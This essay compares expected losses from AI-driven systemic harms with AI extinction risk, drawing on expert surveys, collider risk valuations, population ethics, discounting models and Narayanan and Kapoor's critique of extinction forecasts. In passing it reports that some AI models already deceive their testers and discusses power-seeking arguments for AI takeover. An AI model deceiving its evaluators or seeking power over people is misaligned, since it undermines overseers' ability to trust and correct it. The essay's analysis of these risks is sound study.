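The panel consists of specialists in AI risk, who may be more worried about it than other experts. The researchers cite evidence that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a strong forecasting record do. Inflating every rating equally would not change the order of the risks, but the order could be wrong if specialists in one field are more alarmed about their own subject than specialists in another. The experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about. Of these experts, 125 claimed expertise in AI pursuing its own goals and 66 in inequality and unemployment, so the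 two ratings come partly from different people.

It would also be a mistake to combine the ratings as if the risks were separate. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%.

The researchers didn't estimate this joint probability, and they expect catastrophes to be correlated. Several categories also overlap, so experts may have counted the same disaster under more than one heading. For example, "dangerous capabilities" includes harm caused by misaligned AI, and the definition of power centralization mentions increased inequality.

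The comparison with forecasting tournaments depends heavily on how many deaths count as a catastrophe. The researchers note that tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. A 0.35% chance of 800 million deaths amounts to 2.8 million expected deaths, far more than the 100,000 from a 10% chance of 1 million deaths. Even the lowest forecast, 0.01%, implies 80,000 expected deaths.

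Better thresholds would make a future survey more useful for ranking risks, and the researchers suggest developing them in a separate Delphi study. One option is to add levels above the fifth. The financial thresholds mostly rise a hundredfold per level. If the death thresholds did the same, level 6 would run from 100 million to 10 billion deaths. Extinction would be near the top of that level, but the level would also include events with 82 times fewer deaths. It would be simpler to ask each expert how many of the points they gave to "catastrophic" were for human extinction.

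## Future generations and the particle-collider calculations

The extinction loss calculated so far counts only people now alive. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, and if those generations count, the loss could be millions of times larger. A judge, a legal scholar and several physicists tried to estimate this loss in an earlier dispute over whether particle colliders could destroy the Earth.

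### The collider calculations

The dispute began around 1999 with the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) on Long Island, which collides gold nuclei. Some people feared that a collision would create a "killer strangelet", a speck of exotic matter that would convert every nucleus it touched until it had consumed the planet. When CERN, the European physics laboratory, built the more powerful Large Hadron Collider, the fear shifted to microscopic black holes. Most physicists thought both disasters were theoretically impossible.

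The US judge Richard Posner priced the danger in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). The book also covers asteroids, climate change and bioterrorism, and Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, describes its method as a simple framework based on cost-benefit analysis. The legal scholar Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, retraces how Posner valued extinction:

1. Studies of wages for dangerous jobs put the value of a life at about $5 million. Posner used $50,000, because he guessed that people would pay disproportionately little to avoid an extremely small risk.
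2. For 6 billion people, that makes $300 trillion.
3. Posner doubled the total to allow for future lives, which gives an extinction loss of $600 trillion.

Posner assumed that RHIC had a 1 in 10 million chance of destroying the Earth in each of its ten years. After discounting, the expected loss was $500 million. Before counting that loss, the collider's benefits exceeded its costs by only $400 million, so Posner suggested that it might not be worth running. He also wanted Congress to consider a federal board that could forbid projects posing an undue risk to human survival, as *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) recounts.

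Johnson considers the result too sensitive to its assumptions to mean much. Posner admitted that he had made up the figure of $250 million for the collider's yearly benefit. Raising it to $350 million and cutting the value of a life to $35,000 turns the net loss into a gain of $1.1 billion. Johnson also rejects the lower price for unlikely deaths, since a death is just as bad whether or not anyone expected it.

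That second objection is surely right when the aim is to compare total losses. A one in a million chance of killing 6 billion people means 6,000 expected deaths. If it valued each at $50,000, a government would accept a hundred times as many of these deaths as ordinary workplace deaths. Posner's estimate for extinction also fits badly with his higher estimate for a smaller disaster. Reason magazine reported a talk in which he put the cost of a plague that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, based on $7 million a life plus $300 trillion for pain and suffering. He had put the cost of the death of everyone on Earth at $600 trillion.

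Johnson recalculated the extinction loss in two ways. Valuing each of 6 billion people at $5 million gives $30 quadrillion. To include future generations, Johnson multiplied $129,000, an estimate of the value of one year of life, by 6 billion people and by the 5 billion years until the Sun expands and burns up the Earth, which gives $3.87 septillion ($3.87 × 10²⁴). According to Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the Earth will probably stay habitable for only about a billion years, so the table also gives a figure for that period.

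| Calculation | Extinction loss | Cap for a $1 trillion systemic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Posner | $600 trillion | 1 in 600 |
| Johnson, living people only | $30 quadrillion | 1 in 30,000 |
| Johnson's yearly value for 1 billion years | $774 sextillion | 1 in 770 billion |
| Johnson's yearly value for 5 billion years | $3.87 septillion | 1 in 3.9 trillion |

Johnson did not endorse any of these figures and concluded that cost-benefit analysis is of little use in thinking about the end of the world. He would rather have judges ask how new the scientists' theories are, whether their work could contain mistakes and whether they have reasons to play down the danger. His conclusion is understandable, since the caps differ by a factor of several billion. But the spread comes almost entirely from two choices, the price of a life and the number of future people to count. Wage studies and surveys give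 a reasonable price for a life, so most of the real disagreement is about how many future people to count.

The physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, asked how small the risk would have to be for a collider to be acceptable. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions in space for billions of years without destroying the Moon or turning stars into strange matter at any noticeable rate. From this, physicists worked out upper bounds on the risk from RHIC. One group's main bound was 1 in 50 million over ten years, which the group called safe. Multiplied by 6 billion people, it allows up to 120 expected deaths, and Kent doubts that RHIC would have won approval if it had been certain to kill 120 people. (The true risk could still be zero, because a bound is not an estimate.)

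Kent then borrowed a standard from British guidance on radioactive waste, which called for further safety work until the yearly risk to the most exposed people fell below 1 in a million. A typical accident of this kind might kill about five people. For an accident that would kill 6 billion, an equally strict standard requires a yearly risk well below 1 in 10¹⁵. Counting future generations makes the standard stricter still. If 10 billion people are alive at any time, each lives for 100 years and humanity lasts a billion years, extinction would prevent 10¹⁷ lives. Because that is 10 million times as many as Kent counted before, the acceptable risk drops to well below 1 in 10²² a year.

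Kent's limits are far stricter than any probability cap because they concern how much danger scientists may impose on everyone else. But dividing the 100,000 expected deaths in the first toy example by Kent's count of 10¹⁷ future lives gives a cap of 1 in a trillion, about as low as Johnson's dollar figures imply.

### Whether it is a loss never to exist

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. The second war kills only slightly more people, but Parfit thought it many times worse because it also prevents all the lives that would have followed. This follows from the total view, on which an outcome is better the more wellbeing it contains, regardless of who enjoys it. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Extinction is then terrible for the people it kills, but nobody loses anything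 by never being conceived.

Both views have awkward implications. The total view implies that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. On a simple person-affecting view, it is hard to explain why creating a child who will only suffer would be wrong, since that child would not otherwise have existed. In a lecture in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the politician and economist Andrew Leigh finds it hard to believe that additional worthwhile lives have no value at all. Kent, who counts future lives fully, still asks "a cost to whom?" and suggests that it falls both on the people who never exist and on us, who lose our successors. He concedes that each answer raises difficulties.

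How bad people judge extinction to be depends on what they are asked to consider. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which only 23% of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to think about the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

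Someone could compromise between the two views by counting future lives at only 1% of their full value. With a billion years ahead, the extinction loss based on Johnson's figures is still about $7.7 sextillion, and the cap on the probability of extinction is 1 in 7.7 billion. Anyone who gives future people even a little weight therefore needs to know how long a future to expect.

Shulman and Thornley have a political objection to counting future generations in full. If the absence of those generations would be an overwhelming loss, a government should demand extreme sacrifices from living people for a minuscule reduction in the risk of extinction. It might raise taxes, cut pensions and medical care, and pay for underground colonies whose residents never leave. Voters would soon vote it out. Shulman and Thornley would base policy on the lives of people now alive, plus whatever citizens are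 willing to pay for the sake of later generations. If Americans were willing to pay $5 a year each, for example, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilization.

This is a good reason not to set public budgets by a cap of 1 in a trillion. It doesn't settle which loss is larger, because voters can be unwilling to pay for things that matter a great deal. But someone who ranks harms only to advise a democratic government could reasonably use the caps for people now alive. Shulman and Thornley expect such a policy to reduce existential risk almost as much as one that gives future generations full weight, because many of the best precautions are worth their cost even counting only people now alive.

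### How long a future to count

Discounting shrinks the future most. At a constant rate of 2% a year, one of the rates the EPA uses, a benefit of 1 every year forever is worth

1/1.02 + 1/1.02² + 1/1.02³ + … = 1/0.02 = 50.

With discounting, an endless future is therefore worth only as much as 50 undiscounted years. The 40 or so years that a typical person has left are worth about 28 when discounted the same way, so humanity's whole future is worth only 1.8 times the remaining lives of people now alive. On the equal world valuation, the cap for a $1 trillion loss falls from 1 in 82,000 to about 1 in 150,000, rather than to 1 in hundreds of billions.

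Applying this rate to lives is hard to defend. Leigh points out that at 5% a year, Christopher Columbus would be worth more than all 8 billion people alive today. Even at 2%, one person now would be worth about 20,000 people in 500 years. Ord explains that economists have good reasons to discount money, since people can invest it and later generations will probably be richer and gain less from each extra dollar. Neither reason applies to wellbeing itself. Some people may prefer benefits sooner, but Ord cites experiments in which people were roughly indifferent to the timing of benefits to others.

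A better reason to count the distant future for less is that humanity may not be there to enjoy it. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad starts from a model by Ord in which each century of human existence has the same value v and carries the same extinction risk r. If humanity is sure to survive this century, the expected value from now on is

v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v / r.

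Survival now is worth ten centuries if the extinction risk is 10% per century, and a thousand centuries if it is 0.1%. At $246,000 for each year of life, a century for 8.2 billion people is worth about $202 quadrillion. Ten such centuries are worth $2 quintillion (a quintillion is a thousand quadrillion), which caps the extinction probability at 1 in 2 million for a $1 trillion loss. That cap is about 25 times lower than the cap for people now alive, but nearly 400,000 times higher than the cap for a billion years.

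Thorstad reaches the surprising conclusion that pessimism about extinction can weaken the case for preventing it. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Halving a higher risk gives a larger reduction, but the future it protects is shorter.

The ranking therefore depends on where the later risk comes from. If dangers other than AI will keep threatening humanity, the extinction loss is smaller and the cap is higher. If AI is instead the only danger and carries the same probability p in every century, the expected loss from extinction this century is p × v / p = v, whatever p is. A $1 trillion systemic harm would then rank below extinction even if p were one in a billion, because humanity could otherwise expect to last a billion centuries. This extreme case is hypothetical, since asteroids and the aging Sun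 rule out so long a future.

Thorstad's simple model could understate the loss in two ways. Later centuries may be more valuable than this one, perhaps because more people are alive or live better. If the value grows by v every century, survival now is worth v / r², or 100 times the value of this century at a 10% risk per century. The risk may also fall over time. On the "time of perils" hypothesis, which people often trace to the astronomer Carl Sagan, new technology has made the present unusually dangerous, but humanity will be much safer if it survives the next few centuries.

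If the risk is r for N centuries and a lower r′ after that, survival now is worth

v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] / r + (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v × (1 − r′) / r′.

The first term is the value of the dangerous period, and the second is the value of the safe period weighted by the chance of reaching it. The table applies the model to a $1 trillion loss.

| Extinction risk per century | Centuries that survival is worth | Cap |
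|---|---|---|
| 10% forever | 10 | 1 in 2 million |
| 10% forever, value growing by v each century | 100 | 1 in 20 million |
| 10% for 50 centuries, then 0.1% | 16 | 1 in 3.2 million |
| 10% for 2 centuries, then 0.1% | 900 | 1 in 180 million |
| 0.1% forever | 1,000 | 1 in 200 million |

The dangerous period has to be short for the hypothesis to make much difference. Thorstad compares the situation to facing a 20% chance of death every day. Someone who faces that risk only for a weekend should do a great deal to survive, but someone who faces it for a year will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

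Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting the risk to fall soon. Sagan hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but neither he nor Ord explains in much detail how this would happen or why it would reduce the risk so much. A world government, for example, would consider everyone's survival instead of one nation's. This would raise the stakes less than sevenfold for China and India, which each have over 15% of the world's population, and about 24-fold for the United States, which has about 4%. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural risk this century at 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for all existential risk.

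Thorstad takes more seriously Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument that people should spend more on safety as they get richer, because they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose. Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's model ties the danger to how much people consume, while engineered pandemics and rogue AI come from new technology. In a newer model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, which Leigh cites, technology can raise the risk directly but also provides more means of protection. This answers part of Thorstad's objection, though governments could still spend too little on safety.

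Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI itself could end the dangerous period. Bernard (2023) examines this possibility in *Charting the precipice*, written for the research organization Rethink Priorities. AI may destroy humanity, the argument goes, but if people build a powerful AI that shares their goals, it will protect them from every other danger. Bernard lists 18 premises that the full argument may need, including that such an AI can solve risks unrelated to AI and that the long future it secures will be good. Because each premise is uncertain, Bernard thinks it reasonable to give the whole scenario a low probability, perhaps below 1%.

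Even a 1% chance of a much safer future could dominate the calculation. If there is a 1% chance that the risk drops to one in a million per century after two centuries, and otherwise it stays at 10%, survival now is worth about 9,000 centuries and the cap is 1 in 1.8 billion. Almost all of those centuries come from the 1% chance. Many people are uneasy about letting such a small chance determine the result, and Bernard notes that some decision theories give small probabilities less weight. But anyone who ignores 1% chances would also have to ignore a 1% chance of extinction, which is much harder to defend. A more convincing objection is that the chance of such a safe future is far below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor have particular reason to doubt that AI will make the future that safe, because they consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

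### Harms that last as long as humanity

All these futures lower the cap because the extinction loss grows while the systemic loss stays at $1 trillion. But some systemic harms could outlast the people who first suffer them. Ord draws the value of humanity over time as a curve, so that the area under it is V, the value of the whole future. Extinction would remove all of V. A harm that made every future generation worse off by a fraction d would remove d × V. If AI causes such a harm with probability s, then

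cap = (s × d × V) / V = s × d.

The size of the future cancels out of the comparison, so a 10% chance that AI permanently destroys 30% of the value of everyone's life caps the extinction probability at 3%, whether humanity lasts a thousand years or a billion. The assumed takeover by a small group gives the same cap when only people now alive count.

The result depends on the harm lasting. The table varies how long the harm continues, with s fixed at 10% and d at 30%. In the middle column, the harm has a 50% chance of stopping at the end of each century.

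| Future | Harm lasts 40 years | Even chance of ending each century | Harm lasts as long as humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% extinction risk per century | 0.12% | 0.55% | 3% |
| 0.1% extinction risk per century | 1 in 83,000 | 1 in 17,000 | 3% |
| Endless, discounted at 2% a year | 1.6% | 2.8% | 3% |

The safer the future, the harder it is to rank a temporary harm above extinction. Discounting makes it easier, because it gives little weight to most of the centuries after people would have recovered. Someone who ranks a 40-year dictatorship above extinction and gives weight to future people therefore has a strong motive to discount, but that motive does not justify discounting.

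A permanent harm can be less severe than a dictatorship. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI entrenches discrimination forever, and that 1% of people in every generation then lose 30% of the value of their lives. The cap is then 1 in 3,300, which is higher than the 1 in 82,000 for a $1 trillion loss even though future people now count in full. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this case more easily than a permanent dictatorship, since a loss of 0.3% of humanity's potential is hardly existential. But it is hard to explain why nobody would ever end the discrimination. Ord thinks humanity's values could become locked in at some stage, and a bad start might then persist for millions of years, but few forms of discrimination have lasted even a thousand years unchanged.

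Setbacks are different. Job losses or bad government might delay progress by ten years without changing where humanity ends up. Ord calculates that if humanity's end date is fixed, a short delay costs roughly

(value per year at the end − value per year now) × length of the delay.

If life at the end is ten times as valuable per year as it is now, a ten-year delay loses as much value as 90 years at today's level. This loss is large but doesn't grow with the length of the future, so it is negligible compared with extinction if the future is long enough.

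A person-affecting view could favor systemic harms more than the total view does. Extinction would then count as a loss only to people now alive, while a lasting harm might also count as a loss to people born later. Making everyone 1% worse off for ten centuries would cost as much as ten years of everyone's life, or about $20 quadrillion. Extinction would cost people now alive $82 quadrillion, so ranking the systemic harm first would imply an extinction probability of at most 25%.

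But a harm on that scale would change who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations the people alive would be entirely different. They could hardly complain that the harm had made them worse off, because they would never have lived without it. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. On the strictest person-affecting view, neither loss therefore extends much beyond people now alive, and the caps are roughly what they were before the calculation included future generations.

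## The reply that the ranking implies no probability

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to every cap so far. They think nobody can put a meaningful probability on extinction from AI, so they see no number to compare with a cap.

### The case against extinction forecasts

They give their reasons in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their joint newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They know of only three things a forecaster could use to defend a probability to someone who doubts it: past cases, a reliable model, or the forecaster's own judgment.

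Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the past accidents of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. The choice of class is always somewhat arbitrary, but for car accidents it might change the estimate by only 20% or so. Extinction caused by AI has no such class. People have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with many deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

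A model can make up for missing cases when the process is purely physical. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts, can extrapolate from them to large ones, and can estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress or of how governments will respond to it.

That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting world events, estimated the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100. The median expert said 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion changed neither group's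 estimates much. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written explanations and found speculation instead of quantitative models. In one scenario, an AI cools the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally wipes out humanity.

The wording of the question can affect the answer more than anything else does. The pseudonymous blogger titotal reports in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that college graduates surveyed by the institute gave a median of 2% when asked for a percentage. They gave 1 in 30 million when asked to complete "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning. At least one of those answers must be wrong by a factor of hundreds or more.

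A good track record can sometimes replace an explanation, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it can't do so for rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one never gives an answer below 1%. On a standard scoring rule, it would take around 100 million forecasts to show reliably which is better. The main caps for discrimination and job losses are all below 1%, where track records are least informative.

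Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the forecasts are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and some scoring rules set no limit on the penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens. They set aside the reasons why forecasts might be too low, since they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom. That is reasonable for deciding what a government may forbid. But ranking two harms requires an estimate that is as likely to be too low as too high, so the reasons they set aside matter just as much.

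Narayanan and Kapoor press the point so hard because they worry about policy. Even a 1% risk, multiplied by billions of lives, seems to justify measures as drastic as stopping AI development. They hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they ask policymakers to prefer measures that people with very different values can accept, and that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove false.

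### Speculative risk

Narayanan and Kapoor have a further objection to forecasts of misalignment. They call a risk speculative if its true level may be zero and further research could settle the matter. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled whether it was on course to do so. A 10% chance of nuclear war is different because it mostly reflects uncertainty about how events will unfold, which no observation now could remove.

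Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment in the same class as the asteroid because the argument for it depends on assumptions that research could test. For example, the fear that an AI will follow a badly worded order to a disastrous conclusion assumes that someone gives great power to a system that has never proved itself on smaller tasks. If a robot broke traffic laws because its owner wanted paperclips "as quickly as possible", people would stop using it long before anyone considered letting it run a factory. Some AI models already deceive their testers to a degree, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as an important engineering problem.

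*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives them some support. A common argument for the risk of AI takeover starts from the observation that power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad replies that money would help with many of his goals too, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument needs AI systems to want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Thorstad examines informal arguments and a leading mathematical theorem and finds that none establishes this. That gap in the argument doesn't prove that the danger is zero.

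A speculative risk still belongs in the comparison. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the danger from misalignment is real, and that it would then carry a 10% chance of extinction this decade. The probability of extinction is then 0.5%, more than three times the 0.14% cap for 10 million displaced workers. Astronomers likewise treated YR4's 2% chance of impact as a reason to keep watching. If a risk is speculative, that is a reason to fund research early, provided the research is likely to give an answer before the danger arrives.

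### Whether a cap needs a forecast

Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting website Metaculus, replied that people who refuse to give probabilities still make claims about the future, but in vaguer words. Readers disagree widely, for example, about what "negligible" means. Hickman also pointed out that nuclear escalation has no clear reference class either, and that forecasters have done well on some events that looked hard to predict. On Metaculus, the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on February 11, 2022, thirteen days before the invasion, while newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides.

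The Ukraine example doesn't help much with extinction, since countries have invaded their neighbors many times. Hickman's better point is about Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice. They say restricting AI would probably increase existential risk, which raises the question of how much. They also say governments should choose policies compatible with a range of risk estimates, which raises the question of what range.

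Judging that a probability is below a cap requires less knowledge than estimating it. Someone can be confident that a town has fewer than a million inhabitants without being able to estimate its population. Similarly, to rank job losses above extinction by expected loss, a person only has to judge that the probability of extinction is below 0.14%. They can do this without a forecast, even if they have very poor grounds for choosing between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million.

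Narayanan and Kapoor make a judgment of this kind themselves. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her view as techno-optimistic because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They remarked that this was about a thousand times higher than they would accept for that label, which implies a limit of about 0.015%, or 1 in 6,700. They don't offer this figure as their own estimate, but someone who held it could rank the job losses above extinction. That person could not rank the assumed $1 trillion of discrimination losses above extinction, because doing so requires a probability of at most 1 in 13,500.

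Someone could coherently refuse even to say whether the probability of extinction is above or below the cap, but they couldn't then claim that systemic harms are the larger expected loss. They would have to mean something else by "more important", perhaps that governments have firmer evidence about these harms and so more justification for acting on them. That claim is plausible for discrimination and job losses, which have long histories. It is much weaker for a lasting takeover by a small group using AI, which, like extinction, has no reference class.

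### Probabilities that people report

Reported probabilities cover anything from a few years to all future time, so they need converting before comparison with a ten-year cap. If the risk is constant, a probability P over T years corresponds to

1 − (1 − P)^(10/T)

per decade. The experts' 3% by 2100 covered about 78 years, which works out to roughly 0.4% a decade.

| Who and when | Outcome | Reported | Per decade |
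|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills everyone within a decade | Over 10% | Over 10% |
| Median expert, mid-2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2050 | 5% | 2.1% |
| Median expert, mid-2026, if AI progress is slow | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2050 | 1% | 0.4% |
| Median AI researcher, 2023 | Extinction or similar within 100 years | 5% | 0.5% |
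| Median tournament expert, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.4% |
| Median superforecaster, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.05% |

Hubinger's estimate exceeds even the 3% cap that applies when a lasting takeover is assumed. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that the estimate sounds scientific but has no data behind it, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would. Shendruk also restates "within the next decade" as "by 2030", which shows how easily a time horizon can change when an estimate is repeated. A 10% risk over little more than four years would, at the same rate, exceed 20% over a decade.

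The mid-2026 figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed a standing panel of experts in May and June. Narayanan co-authored *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which introduced this panel. That is consistent with his position, because he and Kapoor have always approved of forecasting AI's progress and its economic effects. They object to using forecasts of extinction to make policy.

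The panel's question covers any AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, so the answers overstate the risk of extinction by an unknown amount. But Narayanan and Kapoor rank systemic harms above catastrophes generally, and each catastrophe covered by the question would be at least a tenth as bad as extinction. If progress is rapid, a 2.1% chance of such a catastrophe per decade is therefore equivalent to at least a 0.21% chance of extinction, which exceeds the 0.14% cap for job losses if Americans die at the same rate as everyone else. If progress is slow, the equivalent is at least 0.04%. The figure for the coming decade could be lower still, since the experts gave only a 0.08% chance of such a catastrophe by 2030 if progress is slow.

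The 2023 figure needs a different correction. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and asked some of them about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), that question set no date, and the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a median of 5% for most versions of the question, including one with a 100-year limit, and 10% for another. If half of the 5% over 100 years were disempowerment that people survive, the extinction part would be about 0.25% a decade.

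The surveys and forecasts from 2022 and 2023 are best read as a record of past views, because AI has advanced so much since. Newer statements often lack a number. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development, but someone could favor that because of job losses. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. People might survive a loss of control, and "meaningful" could mean 1% or 30%.

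Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they had to trust anyone's numbers, they would trust the superforecasters', because past research found that forecasting experts outperform specialists. The choice matters because the superforecasters' median is below the cap for job losses and the specialists' is above it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* has since found that the two groups did equally well overall on 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute says it still hopes to learn, as more questions resolve, whether accuracy over a few years goes with particular views about extinction.

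### If AI may not be normal

Read strictly, Narayanan and Kapoor's conditional ranking requires extinction to be less likely than the cap only if AI is a normal technology, and most people would agree that it is less likely in that case. Anyone unsure whether AI is normal has to average over both possibilities, as in the toy example with 100,000 deaths.

Let c be the credence, or degree of belief, that AI is not normal, and r the chance of extinction in that case. If normal AI carries no extinction risk at all, the ranking holds overall when

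c × r < cap, or c < cap / r.

With r at 10% and a cap of 0.14%, c can be at most 1.4%. The ranking then requires at least 98.6% confidence that AI is normal. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the median outcome, and that requires only a little over 50% confidence.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Kapoor and Narayanan noted in May that GDP growth had been average and that employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that experts, superforecasters and the public all expected the length of software task that AI completes with 80% reliability to grow from 1.5 hours in April to between three and four in December. *AI is not normal technology* also argues that some of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion have failed or soon will.

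It is hard to get to 98.6% from a normal-looking economy. Businesses take time to adopt AI whether or not it is normal, so one would expect the economy to look normal in the early years either way.

A defender of the ranking does better to dispute the 10% chance of extinction if AI is not normal. If that chance is 1%, the ranking is consistent with a credence of up to 14% that AI is not normal, and if it is 0.2%, with a credence of up to 70%. So two people could agree about how likely AI is to be normal and still disagree about the ranking.

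It helps much less to argue that systemic harms would also be larger if AI were not normal. Suppose that in that world the systemic loss was as bad as a 3% chance of extinction, like the assumed takeover by a small group. The ranking then holds when

c × 10% < (1 − c) × 0.14% + c × 3%,

which raises the limit on c from 1.4% to only about 2%.

### If the probability is a range

A person who thinks any single number is false precision might accept a range instead. Systemic harms then rank first if the whole range lies below the cap, and extinction ranks first if the whole range lies above it. If the cap falls inside the range, the range doesn't settle which ranks first.

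In the 2022 tournament, three quarters of the superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% or less. That is at most 0.13% a decade, just under the cap for job losses, so someone who adopted their range could rank job losses first. The middle half of the AI experts gave estimates from 0.03% to 1.6% a decade, a range that includes the job-loss cap. Both groups' ranges are below the 3% cap for an assumed lasting takeover, but the median superforecaster's 0.05% a decade exceeds the discrimination cap of 1 in 13,500, or about 0.007%.

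Very low estimates don't help justify the ranking, because only the top of the range matters. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* puts the 5th percentile of the tournament's nonzero AI forecasts at about 1 in 80 million a year, or 1 in 8 million a decade. A range from there to 1.6% is no more favorable to ranking systemic harms first than a range from 0.03% to 1.6%.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that even the superforecasters' numbers may be vast overestimates, "and we just can't know for sure". But the less anyone can know, the wider the range of probabilities should be, and the harder it is to keep the top of that range below 0.14%. Their critique is therefore as good a reason to doubt a confident ranking that puts systemic harms first as one that puts extinction first.

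They could say that most of the range deserves little weight because the true risk is probably zero. But weighting the range produces a single average. Someone who gives a 90% chance to zero risk and a 10% chance to a 2% risk has an average of 0.2%, which is still above the cap.

### If priority means where effort does most good

A larger problem isn't always the better place to spend the next dollar. Suppose an extra dollar removes a share a of the systemic loss S, or a share b of the extinction risk p. It does more good against the systemic harm when

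a × S > b × p × E, or p < (a / b) × (S / E).

The effect ratio, a / b, multiplies the cap. With an effect ratio of 20, the cap for job losses rises from 0.136% to about 2.7%.

For example, suppose $10 billion of retraining prevents 1% of the $4.6 trillion loss, a benefit of $46 billion. An effect ratio of 20 means the same money would remove only 0.05% of the extinction risk, so a risk of 2.7% would fall to about 2.699%. Under the US valuation, that reduction is also worth about $46 billion. If the risk is below 2.7%, retraining is the better use of the money.

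The ratio of 20 is an assumption, since nobody has measured it. Governments know more about helping unemployed workers than about controlling superintelligence, which suggests a high ratio. But they already spend heavily on unemployment, while the cheapest measures against a neglected danger may still be unfunded. The ratio could well be below 1, which would lower the cap.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a more specific reason to think that efforts to prevent extinction achieve little. They believe that restricting access to powerful AI, for instance by requiring licenses or banning the release of downloadable models, would make matters worse. The knowledge needed to build such models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so a government would need ever harsher surveillance to enforce the limits, and criminals would ignore them anyway. They contrast AI with nuclear weapons, where controls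 have worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and rival states can match the leading models within months.

Restrictions would also leave a few companies supplying everyone. A flaw in one widely used model would expose every product built on it, as happened in the 2000s when worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows. Outside researchers would lose the close access they need for safety work, and defenders would lose tools for finding weaknesses before attackers do. If a restricted model leaked, a society that had relied on the restrictions would have few other protections.

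Their alternative is resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from any kind of shock. It includes early warning systems, whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reporting, research on risks, and support for a free press and fair labor markets. Money spent this way can reduce both losses, so its benefit is a × S + b × p × E and nobody has to decide which harm ranks first. Resilience is probably the best answer to anyone who thinks the comparison is a distraction, and it also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for policies that people with very different beliefs can accept.

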